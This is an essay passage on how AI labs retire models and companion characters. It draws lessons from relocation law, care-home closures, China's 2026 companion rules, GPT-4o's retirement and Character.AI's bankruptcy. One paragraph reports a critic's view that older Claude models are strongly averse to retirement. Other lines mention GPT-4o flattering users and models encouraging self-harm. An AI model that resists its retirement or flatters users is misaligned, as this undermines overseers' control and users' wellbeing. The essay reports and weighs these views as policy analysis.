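Congress passed the Uniform Relocation Act in 1970, 12 years after Boston began demolishing the West End. The act covers people who lose their homes to projects that the federal government runs or funds. Its regulations normally require an agency to give residents at least 90 days' written notice of the earliest date they may have to move. The agency must also make at least one comparable replacement home available to them, and three or more where possible.

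Under the regulations, an agency that sends the notice before it has found a comparable home must tell residents in the notice that they won't have to leave until 90 days after one becomes available. An agency therefore can't just wait out the 90 days without finding one. A comparable home must be decent, safe, affordable and large enough, reasonably close to the resident's work, and able to serve the same purposes as the old one. It needn't have every feature of the old home, and the definition doesn't cover what the old home meant to the resident.

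An agency can give less than the usual 90 days' notice if staying would put residents' health or safety in substantial danger.

Under the health care law of 2010, the administrator of a nursing home that takes part in Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, must give residents, their representatives and the authorities at least 60 days' written notice of a closure. The notice must include a state-approved plan for moving each resident somewhere that suits their needs, taking their wishes into account. The home can't admit anyone new once the administrator submits the notice. When the government ends a home's participation, it sets whatever date it thinks appropriate, so it can act faster if residents are in danger.

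### What happened when care homes closed

Care-home moves are a hard test of whether warning and preparation help, because many residents are too frail to recover easily from a badly managed move. In 1963 C. Knight Aldrich and Ethel Mendkoff reported on the closure of the Chicago Home for Incurables. About 32% of its residents died in the first year, compared with the 19% expected from the home's earlier death rates. The excess was greatest in the first three months. Residents who were angry about the closure, or who took the news calmly, tended to survive better than those who became depressed or lost touch with reality.

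When a veterans' hospital in Montreal moved chronically ill older patients in the 1970s, staff first ran a programme to prepare them. J. P. Zweig and J. Z. Csank reported in 1975 that deaths did not rise in the following year. The contrast with the Chicago study suggests that preparation saves lives, but the patients, the buildings and the quality of care differed too. Both studies compared residents' death rates with those from earlier years, so an unusually bad or good winter could also have affected the results.

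Later reviews by Nicholas Castle in 2001 and by Jacquie Holder and David Jolley in 2012 found that some studies recorded more illness or death after a move while others recorded no change. Preparation is a plausible reason for the difference, but this is hard to test because managers who prepare residents well probably also choose better homes for them and monitor them more closely afterwards. Researchers would need to give similar residents different amounts of preparation for the same move, and few councils would agree to prepare some of them badly.

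The best-known British evidence comes from Birmingham, where the city council closed its care homes for older people and linked day centres. Jon Glasby, Suzanne Robinson and Kerry Allen of the University of Birmingham interviewed residents, families, care staff and the people who assessed residents for their moves. They also surveyed residents' health and quality of life before the change and over about a year. The closures distressed many people at first, but outcomes stayed the same or improved for most of those who took part.

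The Birmingham study shows that a closure need not leave most residents worse off, but it had no comparison group of residents whose homes stayed open, so it can't show how many would have done better without a closure. A survey like this also loses people who die or become too ill to answer, which makes the average look better. Glasby and his colleagues' 2011 good-practice guide emphasizes how staff use the notice period more than its length. It recommends experienced assessors who get to know each resident, a pace that suits the person, and keeping groups of friends together.

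Losing access to a chatbot is far less dangerous than moving house at 90, so the death rates don't apply to retiring AI models, but the point about preparation probably does. Users who are told only the retirement date have to do all the preparation themselves.

### China's custom characters

In July 2026, users of several general-purpose Chinese chatbots, mainly ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, lost the characters they had created. The apps had let people set up an "agent" with its own name, personality and voice, and many people used this feature to make companions. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* puts Doubao's monthly users at 382 million in May, but nobody outside the company knows how many of them had a companion. The last published count was 8 million agents in 2024, when the app had 26 million monthly users.

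The immediate cause was a set of rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Five government departments published the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives, or to induce emotional dependence in anyone. Companies must file safety assessments once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

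The rules did not ban companions for adults. 吕 (2026) reported in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切* that people could still create humanlike characters in other ByteDance products, including its companion app Maoxiang. A source told the reporter that a general-purpose app had too many user-made characters, of too many kinds, to review them all as the regulators required. ByteDance and Alibaba apparently found it easier to remove the feature than to make it comply.

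Doubao gave users 12 days' notice on the night of Friday 3 July. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason and 15 July as the date. Qwen posted its notice the next morning, six days before its user-made characters stopped working on 10 July. When Doubao told its users, the companies had known the final text of the rules for 84 days. But 吕 reported that regulators still hadn't published detailed standards in early July, so the companies may not have known until late what compliance would involve.

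Qwen's users lost access to their old conversations immediately after the shutdown. Doubao's users could read and save theirs until 15 October, and the notice advised them to take screenshots or export the text, according to 第一财经's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026). They could use those extra 92 days to save records but not to say goodbye, because the characters no longer replied.

Reports conflict on whether users could take a character with them. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a three-month period for moving characters to Maoxiang, while The Next Web found no way to transfer a character's memory. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) helps to reconcile them. It reports that users could import messages into a separate app, but only by selecting them by hand, and not if somebody else had created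 the character.

### Four people and twelve days

The same article describes several users during the notice period. One of them, a graduate student called Xiaojing, had been talking to a character from her favourite game for 673 days when she opened Doubao's notice on 3 July. She immediately began trying to move the character to a different app. She couldn't transfer any conversations because another user had created the character, so she typed out its personality and appearance in the new app, but the copy gave incoherent answers. On the last night she said goodnight to the original as usual.

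Yezi had modelled her character on a former boyfriend. The day after the notice, she paid to have 35,000 messages exported. She then condensed them into a few thousand words of essential memories, and within days she had a new version running elsewhere. She spent the rest of the notice period on an imaginary trip around the world with the original.

Cheng Yu also knew the date, but she runs a hotpot restaurant, often works until one in the morning, and never found time to think about the parting. She was discussing dinner with her character when she got a system message that the character had been deleted. Her last message, asking it to wait for her to come home, did not go through.

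Zhan Wei found out three days after the shutdown, when she opened the app to talk about a relative who had just died. According to 吕, the pages in both apps had stopped showing the notice by 4 July, the day after Doubao put it up. Someone who was away from the app that weekend could easily have missed it.

Journalists chose these people to write about, and some of them may appear in more than one report. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman who, like Yezi, had exchanged 35,000 messages with a character based on a former boyfriend, and who said that no replacement had felt the same. If she is Yezi, the satisfaction she expressed in August did not last. Even these few cases show why the length of notice is a poor measure of its value. All four people officially had the same 12 days. Yezi had enough time for what she wanted to do, Cheng Yu knew the date but didn't have enough time, and Zhan Wei neither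 knew the date nor had enough time. Xiaojing's main problem was that she couldn't take anything with her.

People who wanted to object got little from the notice period. Users suggested paid access or identity checks as alternatives to closure. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes some users uninstalling the apps in protest and others starting a social media campaign that urged people to call the authorities and the companies. Consumer websites received nearly a thousand complaints. By mid-August the companies had not replied publicly.

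### What the Chinese rules say about warning users

Article 20 of the rules requires a provider that stops offering a humanlike service to tell users in advance or, if it can't, to publish an announcement promptly (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, a full translation by a Japanese law firm). The article sets no minimum notice period, so an hour's warning would seem to satisfy it. It also doesn't require the provider to give a reason or offer a replacement.

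The final text is firmer than the draft about giving notice, but less clear about whether a company must give it when removing a single function. In the draft, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), China's internet regulator, proposed that companies handle the removal of "related functions" properly, through measures such as advance notice and public statements. The final text mentions only stopping the service. One could argue that Doubao's characters were a humanlike service in their own right, in which case Article 20 would cover their removal, or that Doubao is the service and continued without them.

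The article does not cover changes of personality. If new technology changes a service significantly, the provider must send the regulator a safety assessment, but no article requires it to tell users.

Article 16 lets users copy their chat records, whereas the draft provided only for deletion. The Next Web is therefore wrong to say that the rules give people no right to take their data out, although copying a conversation falls well short of moving a character. The benefit was limited because the rules took effect on the day Doubao removed its characters and five days after Qwen removed its user-made ones.

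### How the notice periods compare

The table lists these cases alongside the earlier ones. The notice period runs from the company's announcement to the day the model or feature changed or stopped working.

| Case | Notice | What users had afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | None | Earlier version restored after seven weeks to people who had joined before the change |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | About a week | No service |
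| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Model restored to subscribers within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models in the same app |
| Doubao's characters, July 2026 | 12 days | Old conversations readable for three months |
| Claude models in Anthropic's API, 2024–2026 | 60 to 189 days | A recommended replacement |

Developers who use Claude through the API get by far the longest notice. Anthropic promises them at least 60 days and emails those using the model. It has sometimes given much more, including 189 days for Claude Opus 3 and 181 for Claude 2, but all six of its announcements since December 2025 have given between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic also publishes a date until which it expects to keep each current model available, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027. Developers can plan around these dates long before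 Anthropic announces a retirement.

There is a practical reason for treating developers better. When a model leaves the API, requests to it fail and software that depends on it may stop working, whereas in a consumer app a newer model can take over the conversation. This reasoning accounts for Dana's kind of loss but not Owen's, since for him the loss is having a new model take over. OpenAI made a similar distinction in 2026, when it let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs for 64 days after the announcement but gave everyone else 15 days.

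Critics sometimes express notice as a share of the time a model was available. GPT-4o left ChatGPT 641 days after its launch, and OpenAI announced the date 15 days beforehand:

15 ÷ 641 ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3%

This ratio is a poor measure of whether 15 days was enough, even though it looks very low. Alice and Ross Llewellyn had lived at Harbor View for almost thirty years. A full 90 days under the Uniform Relocation Act would have been about 0.8% of that time, but it would have helped them far more than the one month they had to find another home. The ratio also makes the same notice look more generous for short-lived models. GPT-5.1 was in ChatGPT for 118 days, so 15 days' notice would have been almost 13% of that time, although Dana would have needed the same three weeks to replace it.

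The model's age also doesn't show how long a particular person had used it. Someone who started using GPT-4o a month before the announcement had notice equal to a third of their total time with it, and may not have cared that it was being retired. The relocation rules avoid this problem because they base the notice period on how long it takes to move. Everyone gets 90 days, whether they have lived in a place for two years or forty.

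### Reasons to keep notice short

Long notice could prolong distress. Anxiety was common among residents of the German villages facing demolition at Garzweiler, but they didn't know whether it would go ahead, so this is better evidence that uncertainty causes distress than that long notice with a fixed date does. Users of Character.AI, a large American companion app, are now in a similar position. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and hopes to complete a sale by early December, 爱范儿 reported. The service may close if no buyer appears, but subscriptions are still renewing.

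Boston's West Enders grieved despite years of warning. The city classed their district as a slum five years before the demolition began, but Herbert Gans found that many residents did not believe until very late that it would be demolished. Longer notice may therefore help less than its length suggests, because people put off preparing for something they don't want or don't expect. No study has followed AI users through notice periods of different lengths, so nobody knows when more warning stops helping and starts to make the wait worse.

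Safety is a stronger reason for a short notice period. If a lab has good evidence that a model encourages self-harm or delusions, each extra week exposes more people to that risk, and the people most reluctant to leave may be among those most at risk. The woman Sixth Tone interviewed about her former boyfriend said her chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. China's rules require a provider to restrict functions or suspend a service when it finds a major safety risk, and the American relocation rules also make an exception for danger.

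But that exception requires the agency to decide that 90 days is impracticable in that case. A lab that cites safety should likewise be able to name the danger and explain why it can't control it for a few more weeks. OpenAI did not cite safety when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, and it had already kept the model available for almost six months after restoring it. It would be hard to argue that 60 days' notice was too dangerous when 15 was acceptable. A lab could also reduce the risk without ending access for everybody. It could close the old model to new users as soon as it announces the retirement, as a closing nursing home stops admitting residents, and still send conversations that show acute distress to a safer model.

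Cost also limits how much notice a company can give, especially a small one. 爱范儿 put Character.AI's losses at $8 million to $9 million a month, and a company losing that much may be unable to promise 60 days. A large lab that already runs dozens of old models for developers can less credibly claim that it can't afford a few more weeks.

### Time without somewhere to go

Doubao's users had 104 days between the first notice and the loss of their records, more than the Uniform Relocation Act gives a family to leave its home. Xiaojing would have had the same difficulty with twice as much time, because the app gave her nothing to transfer and the alternatives couldn't imitate the character. Displaced tenants had similar trouble when few landlords would accept their rent vouchers. The people Kayongo-Male found content after urban renewal had enough time to look for a home, but they also had generous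 compensation and good homes to choose from.

A lab could borrow the American rule and start the notice period only once a comparable replacement is available. This would work fairly well for Dana, who could run her manuals through both models and report where the new one failed, so that the lab could fix the faults or extend the deadline. Owen values the model's manner, so there may never be a comparable replacement for him, and a strict version of the rule would let him keep the old model running indefinitely. The relocation rules avoid that outcome by defining "comparable" by a home's function, not its meaning to the resident. Under the same definition, Owen would have to switch models when Dana did, and notice could give him at most a reliable date, time for a last conversation, and a copy of the earlier ones.

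## Keeping the old model, moving to a new one, or recreating it

Owen wants the model he used to talk to, so a copy of their old conversations would be little comfort. A lab can keep that model running for everybody or only for some customers, store its weights, or publish them. It can also pass users' records to a newer model, or make the newer model sound like the old one. Keeping the model running for everybody preserves the most, and making a newer model sound like it preserves the least. Storing the weights does nothing for users until somebody runs them.

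### Leaving the old model in the app

Legacy access means people can keep using an old model after a newer one becomes the default. In its fullest form, everyone who could use the model before can still use it in the same app, with the same memories and conversations, so Dana's instructions keep working and Owen's evenings don't change.

Even if a lab keeps an old model available, the model may not stay quite the same. The lab can edit its system prompt or let another model answer some messages, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in September 2025. Old models also have no information about recent events unless they look it up, and they may not work with new features of the app. Anthropic warns developers that models awaiting retirement are likely to be less reliable than current ones. If an old model has a dangerous fault, such as failing to detect signs that a teenager may harm themselves, the lab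 must either leave the fault in place or alter the model that people wanted to keep.

Some invented figures show why Anthropic says it can't afford to keep every model running. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, which costs $25 a month to store. To answer users, the lab needs at least one server with eight chips, each costing $3 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the server costs:

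8 × $3 × 730 = $17,520 a month

On these figures, running the model costs about 700 times as much as storing it, even if hardly anyone uses it. Running twenty old models would cost at least $350,400 a month.

The cost per person falls when many users share it. Fortune estimated that 100,000 people a day still chose GPT-4o. If ten such servers could handle them all, the cost would be $1.75 per person per month. A real lab would also need engineers to maintain the system, and when chips are scarce, it couldn't use the same chips for other work. Still, cost is a much weaker reason for withdrawing a model that 100,000 subscribers use daily than for not keeping every model.

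### Offering a way back

A lab can also replace a model but let people return to the old version, as Replika did for some users in 2023. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such an offer helps. They recruited 499 people online and analysed the answers of the 320 who turned out to be real users of AI companion apps. Most thought of their companion as a friend, and about three-quarters had no paid subscription.

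Participants imagined that the company had just updated the app. Some, chosen at random, read that their companion had turned cold and now rejected their attempts to spend time together, while others read that it thought and acted as before. In half the versions, users could also return to the companion as it was before the update. The table shows the average of how much participants expected to mourn the original, on a 100-point scale.

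| Imagined update | No way back | Return offered |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

When a companion had turned cold, the offer reduced people's mourning by nearly a quarter, apparently by making them less inclined to think they had lost the original at all. They still expected to mourn more than twice as much as people who got the same offer but whose companion hadn't changed. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that avoiding such changes is better than offering to undo them.

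When nothing had changed, the offer nearly doubled mourning, though from a very low level. The researchers suggest it made people suspect a hidden difference between the two versions. A lab that put an "old version" button beside every minor update might therefore worry some users for no reason.

Participants only imagined the update and answered straight away, so the experiment can't show whether returning to an old companion would have satisfied them, or for how long. Unlike most users of real apps, they also had no reason to doubt the company's promise.

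### Hoping for a return that isn't on offer

Poonsiriwong and colleagues at MIT studied posts by Reddit users, many of whom had no such promise. An AI model picked out 86,551 posts that might describe the end or disruption of a bond with an AI companion. The researchers then analysed about 800 posts over six rounds, stopping when they found no new kinds of reaction.

Users who believed their loss was reversible often tried one repair after another. One kept archives of conversations, letters and shared adventures, and repeatedly loaded them into a chatbot while expecting the companion to fail again. This user wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain."

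People who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on it and move on. So were people who had ended things themselves. One of them gave up a chatbot by following strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character, and said it was important not to go through it alone. Another had gained the confidence to come out as transgender by talking to a companion, then left because they wanted to live that life offline. Leaving hurt, but they said goodbye to the forum and didn't ask for help getting the companion back.

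The study is qualitative, so it describes these patterns without measuring how common they are or showing what causes them. People who choose to leave are probably more ready to leave than people whose app changes overnight. Someone whose repair worked may also have little reason to post again. The posts came mostly from English-language forums, and the researchers did not follow anyone from loss to recovery.

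The two studies seem to conflict, since the experiment suggests that being able to go back helps people, while the MIT study suggests that hoping to go back can trap them. The difference is probably whether they can actually go back. A button that restores the old model gives users what they want within a minute, whereas a user trying to recreate it with an archive and a new prompt can always try once more. A lab that can restore the old model has good reason to offer that, and one that can't should say so plainly. It could also let users close the old model themselves, on a day they choose before the deadline. This would take very little effort and might give some of them the kind of ending that people in the MIT study seemed to find easier.

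### Why few tenants went back

Displaced tenants have often had a right to return that was limited in practice. By the highest estimate, only a quarter of HOPE VI residents went back, partly because the rebuilt sites usually had fewer public housing units than before and managers often screened applicants more strictly. Rebuilding also took years, by which time many former residents had settled elsewhere and some preferred to stay.

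A low rate of return is therefore weak evidence that people never wanted to go back, just as GPT-4o's low use was weak evidence that few people liked it. Usage counts also miss part of an old model's value. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the offer alone made people expect to mourn less.

The tenants who did return found different buildings, different neighbours and new rules. A lab can do much better than a city here, because it can restore a model's weights exactly. Users may still be disappointed if the lab changes the system prompt, leaves out a familiar voice or loses their saved memories.

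### Access for paying customers

Labs that keep an old model often restrict it to paying users, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025. The clearest example after a formal retirement is Claude Opus 3, which all paying users of the Claude app could still select after January 2026. Developers and researchers could apply for API access, and Anthropic said it intended to approve requests liberally.

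Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because people inside and outside the company were so fond of it. Anthropic describes the model as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. Researchers also found it unusually interesting to study, and Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it came out in March 2024.

A subscriber attached to Opus 3 loses almost nothing. People who can't pay lose the model entirely, and they may include some of those with the fewest other people to talk to. The arrangement also depends on the goodwill of Anthropic, which calls it an early, experimental step and did not say in its announcement how long access would last.

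Anthropic also didn't promise the same for later models. It retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from its API on 19 February 2026, six weeks after Opus 3. If a lab saves models mainly because people love them, it will tend to help users like Owen more than users like Dana. A model that applies a house style reliably may have few admirers and still be hard to replace. Anthropic says it eventually wants to preserve models in a way that is "scalable and equitable", but it hasn't yet worked out when it can offer continued access.

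### Keeping the weights in storage

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its public models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company. Anthropic called this a small, low-cost first step, meant to keep open the possibility of making old models available again.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and to keep the transcripts with the weights. The interviewers ask the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic did not commit to acting on these preferences. It says the answers may depend on the context, and on whether the model trusts the company or believes the interview is genuine.

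The interviews have had some practical results. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published the first version of its guidance for people facing a change of model. Opus 3 asked for somewhere to share its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Subscribers could read the essays, but these were written for a general audience and don't replace a conversation with the model.

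Some critics, concerned mainly for the models themselves, think storage and interviews are not enough. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) writes on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired. She writes that newer ones are less so, which she suspects may be an unhealthy adaptation to how labs treat them. Anthropic also treats the welfare of its models as an open question, and calls it the most speculative of its reasons for caution. If the critics are right, labs have a reason to keep models running regardless of how many people miss them. But their evidence concerns what models say about retirement, so labs can learn little from it about what users would gain.

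For users, the immediate benefit of stored weights is small. Nobody can talk to a model in storage, and to recreate the app around it, the lab would also need the system prompt, the software that runs the model and each user's records. Storage may even prolong some people's grief. In its documentation for developers, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". That is a reasonable goal, but it tells users only that the model still exists and may come back, not when. This is close to Boss's description of ambiguous loss, and the MIT study suggests that some people will find such uncertainty hard to stop thinking about.

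### Publishing the weights

If a lab published the weights, users would no longer depend on it to run the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI do this with GPT-4o. The proposal asks only for the finished model, under a suitable licence. OpenAI could keep its training data, methods and internal tools private, and would not have to run the model. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considers GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to withhold permanently.

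AI companies have released model weights before. OpenAI published the weights of two other models, called gpt-oss, two days before it first removed GPT-4o in August 2025. Later that month, Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, which had been its best model the year before. The files came to about 500 gigabytes, and xAI's instructions called for eight chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Few people have such a machine at home. Most users would have to rent one or subscribe to a company that ran the model for them, so they would still depend on a provider. But several companies could offer the same model, and if one closed, users could move to another.

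Video game players have made a similar demand. The YouTuber Ross Scott began the Stop Killing Games campaign in 2024 after the publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers for The Crew, a racing game that nobody could play without them. The campaign asks publishers to leave each game playable when they stop supporting it, for instance by adding an offline mode or letting players run their own servers. It doesn't ask publishers to run servers forever. Well over a million Europeans signed its official petition to the European Union, which obliged the European Commission to respond formally, though not to propose a law. The British government said in response to a separate petition that it had no plans to change consumer law.

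Video Games Europe, the industry's trade body, objected that companies couldn't protect players' data or remove illegal content on servers run by others, and might still be liable for what happened there. It also argued that the demand would make some online games too expensive to create. Ubisoft has since added an offline mode to The Crew 2, so a publisher can sometimes do what the campaign asks, even for a game designed to run online.

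The case for games is stronger than the case for models in two respects. Many players had bought The Crew outright and reasonably expected to keep it, while ChatGPT's users pay by the month. Publishing an old racing game is also fairly safe, whereas people who have a model's weights can train away its refusals and safety rules, and the lab can't recall the copies. This matters especially for GPT-4o, because OpenAI faces lawsuits linking the model to suicides, and the people most eager to run it could include some it had harmed. A lab could reasonably publish one retired model and refuse to publish another, depending on how much harm each could do if misused.

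### Moving memories to a new model

Memory and chat records are easier and much cheaper to move than a model. But when an app has no automatic transfer, users have to do most of the work, as Yezi found when she rebuilt her Doubao companion. Copying intimate conversations also increases the risk that someone will leak them.

Whether such a move succeeds depends partly on what the user thinks the companion is, so the same transfer could leave one user content and another bereaved. One person in the MIT study wrote that their companion had started on GPT and was "now running in Kindroid", another companion app, apparently regarding it as the same companion. Another user had a family of characters in GPT-4o and realised that they would keep their memories in GPT-5, but wrote that "they wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with".

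Kiruna, a mining town in northern Sweden, shows what can happen when people move the treasured parts of a place to a new site. Mining has made the ground beneath the town unstable, so the state-owned mining company, LKAB, is paying to move the town centre a few kilometres east. In August 2025 engineers put the 672-tonne wooden church, which opened in 1912, on trailers and drove it five kilometres in two days. It arrived intact. The old town hall was also protected, but the town demolished it and moved its clock tower to the new centre.

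Jennie Sjöholm's 2016 doctoral thesis on the move described how officials' views of which buildings counted as heritage changed during the planning. Users who reduce years of messages to a few pages must also choose what to keep, often within days. They may not know which details mattered until the new model gets one wrong.

The surroundings were harder to move. The original planner had put Kiruna on a slope and curved its streets to break the wind. Climate researchers at the University of Gothenburg warned in 2025 that the new centre could be up to 10°C colder in winter, because it lies in a hollow where cold air collects. So a landmark can arrive undamaged in a place that feels quite different. Saved memories, like the church, can be moved intact, but a model's personality, like the climate, is harder to carry over. The comparison has limits, because neither study measured whether keeping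 the church made residents miss the old town less.

For Dana, memory transfer could solve most of the problem if the new model followed her saved instructions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend running the old and new models side by side during a transition, which would let her check whether it does. They also recommend exports in open, readable formats, so that records remain useful if the next app also closes.

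### Making the new model sound like the old one

A lab can imitate an old model's tone with a few lines in the system prompt, or more thoroughly by training a new model on the old one's replies. Users can try the first method themselves by describing the manner they miss and pasting in examples. This takes little effort and keeps the new model's abilities. But the result is only a likeness, and it may not respond to something new as the old model would have.

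Users' own attempts to recreate a companion have had mixed results, as Yezi and Xiaojing found with their Doubao characters. One person in the MIT study had "partially" reincarnated a companion on Google's Gemini. A written description tends to capture things that are easy to put into words, such as pet names and favourite jokes, but is less likely to capture when the old model would have asked a question and when it would have stayed on the subject.

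OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm may be enough for people who found the replacement a little curt, but they are unlikely to satisfy someone who wanted GPT-4o itself. A lab can reproduce the quality it measures and still miss the one users cared about, as with the Keemans' empathy scores.

Labs could test an imitation before relying on it. They could show attached users pairs of replies to their own messages, without saying which came from the old model, and then let them talk to each model for a week. If people couldn't tell the difference, or didn't mind it, the lab would have good evidence that they no longer needed the old model. The test should include messages from people in distress and people with bad ideas, because a faithful copy of GPT-4o as it was in late April 2025 would also flatter users. Labs have good reason to prefer an imitation without such faults to the original,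 but they should tell users which parts of the old manner they deliberately dropped.

### When the company fails

All of these options except published weights and exported records depend on the company staying in business. Character.AI's bankruptcy, which began in a Delaware court on 12 October 2026, tests what users keep when a company fails. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users they could export their data or delete their accounts while it looked for a buyer.

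Users could legally object to the sale, but not easily. According to the court notice reproduced in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), written objections had to reach the court by 18 November, 13 days after the company posted the notice and six days before final bids were due. At the later hearing, people could still object to how the auction was run or to a newly chosen buyer.

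A company called Smirks and Pangs made the opening bid of $10 million for the app. It had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. The sale would include conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the proposed agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor restricted what it could do with the data.

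The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell its users' data and could not use bankruptcy to escape that promise. A lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly* described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

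Smirks and Pangs won the auction with an improved bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption, while the accounts and data of under-18s would not go to the buyer. The company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, and said the new owner would maintain its safety and privacy standards. A judge is due to consider the deal on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

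If the judge approves the sale, Character.AI's adult users will do far better than Soulmate's, who lost everything in about a week. But they won't have chosen the new owner, and the announcement doesn't promise that the buyer will leave the models as they are. Continuity also conflicts with privacy, because a character can continue as its user knows it only if the buyer receives the conversations, which may include things the user has told nobody else. Users who distrust the buyer can delete their accounts, but they will then lose their characters too.

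Disney separately won a $20 million licence to some of Character.AI's technology. The licence doesn't cover the app or users' conversations, so part of the technology could survive the app's closure without helping the people who used it. Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights is also limited, because it lasts only as long as the company. A lab could reduce that risk by depositing copies with an independent archive, on terms that bind anyone who buys the company. Software firms already make such arrangements for customers who depend on a program, in case its maker goes bankrupt.

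## Giving users a say in the decision

A lab that offers legacy access or archives a model's weights still decides alone to retire the model, and most users hear about it afterwards. The lab could involve users earlier. Cities have more experience of doing this than labs do. Residents have fought demolition for decades, and in London some can now vote on it.

### Why people defend places

In *Rethinking NIMBYism*, the environmental psychologist Patrick Devine-Wright (2009) argued that many people who object to a wind farm or a block of flats are protecting a place they are attached to. Developers often dismiss them as NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), which implies that they are selfish and would accept the same project near somebody else. Devine-Wright described five stages in how people respond to a proposed change. They become aware of it, interpret what it would mean for the place, evaluate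 whether that is good or bad, cope with it, and may finally act.

Owen, the invented user who confides in his model most nights, could go through the same stages. He sees a notice in the app and reads on a forum that the new model is colder. He decides he is losing something, talks to other users about it, and perhaps signs a petition. Many people never reach the last stage, so a lab can't assume that users who say nothing agree with its decision.

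A survey of 488 residents in two coastal towns in North Wales, where a company wanted to build a large offshore wind farm, supports part of this account. In one town, people strongly attached to the place tended to see the turbines as a threat to its scenery, which they valued, and to oppose the project. The strength of the link between attachment and opposition also depended on how much residents trusted the main parties involved.

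Some objectors may still be selfish. MaREI's *Public Response to RE Developments* (2018) quotes research that found many supporters with reservations, some people protecting a place, a few outright opponents and "perhaps, some self-interested NIMBYs". Lewicka's review suggests that attachment may explain why some people protest but doesn't reliably predict who will.

One reason may be that people need contact with each other to organise. According to *Community Responses to Environmental Threat* (Mihaylov, Perkins and Stedman, 2020), attached residents spend more time in their neighbourhood and talk more with their neighbours, which makes joint action easier. A model's users first have to find each other online, and someone who talks to a model instead of joining forums may never do so.

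### Being told, being heard and having power

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, ranked eight ways officials involve the public, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what each might mean when a lab retires a model.

| Rung | Arnstein's group | Example |
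|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Non-participation | The old model tells users that the change is good for them |
| Therapy | Non-participation | The lab treats objections as a sign of unhealthy attachment |
| Informing | Tokenism | A notice gives the date |
| Consultation | Tokenism | The lab surveys users but doesn't promise to act on the answers |
| Placation | Tokenism | The lab picks a few users for an advisory panel |
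| Partnership | Citizen power | The lab and elected users must agree on the date |
| Delegated power | Citizen power | Users decide who keeps access, within a budget |
| Citizen control | Citizen power | Users run the model themselves |

By this measure, even 90 days' notice reaches only the third rung. Arnstein called information and consultation legitimate steps towards full participation, but she objected to officials who stop there. She wrote that without a shift in power, participation is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". It lets officials say that they considered everyone's views, although only some people benefit.

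The ladder ranks forms of participation by how much power they give people, but people don't always want more power. Dana, the invented editor of technical manuals, might prefer a reliable date for the model's retirement to a seat on a committee.

### London's estate ballots

Since 18 July 2018, landlords who want money from the Greater London Authority (GLA), the city's regional government, to redevelop a housing estate have first had to win a vote of the estate's residents. The rule applies when a plan involves demolishing any social homes and building at least 150 new homes.

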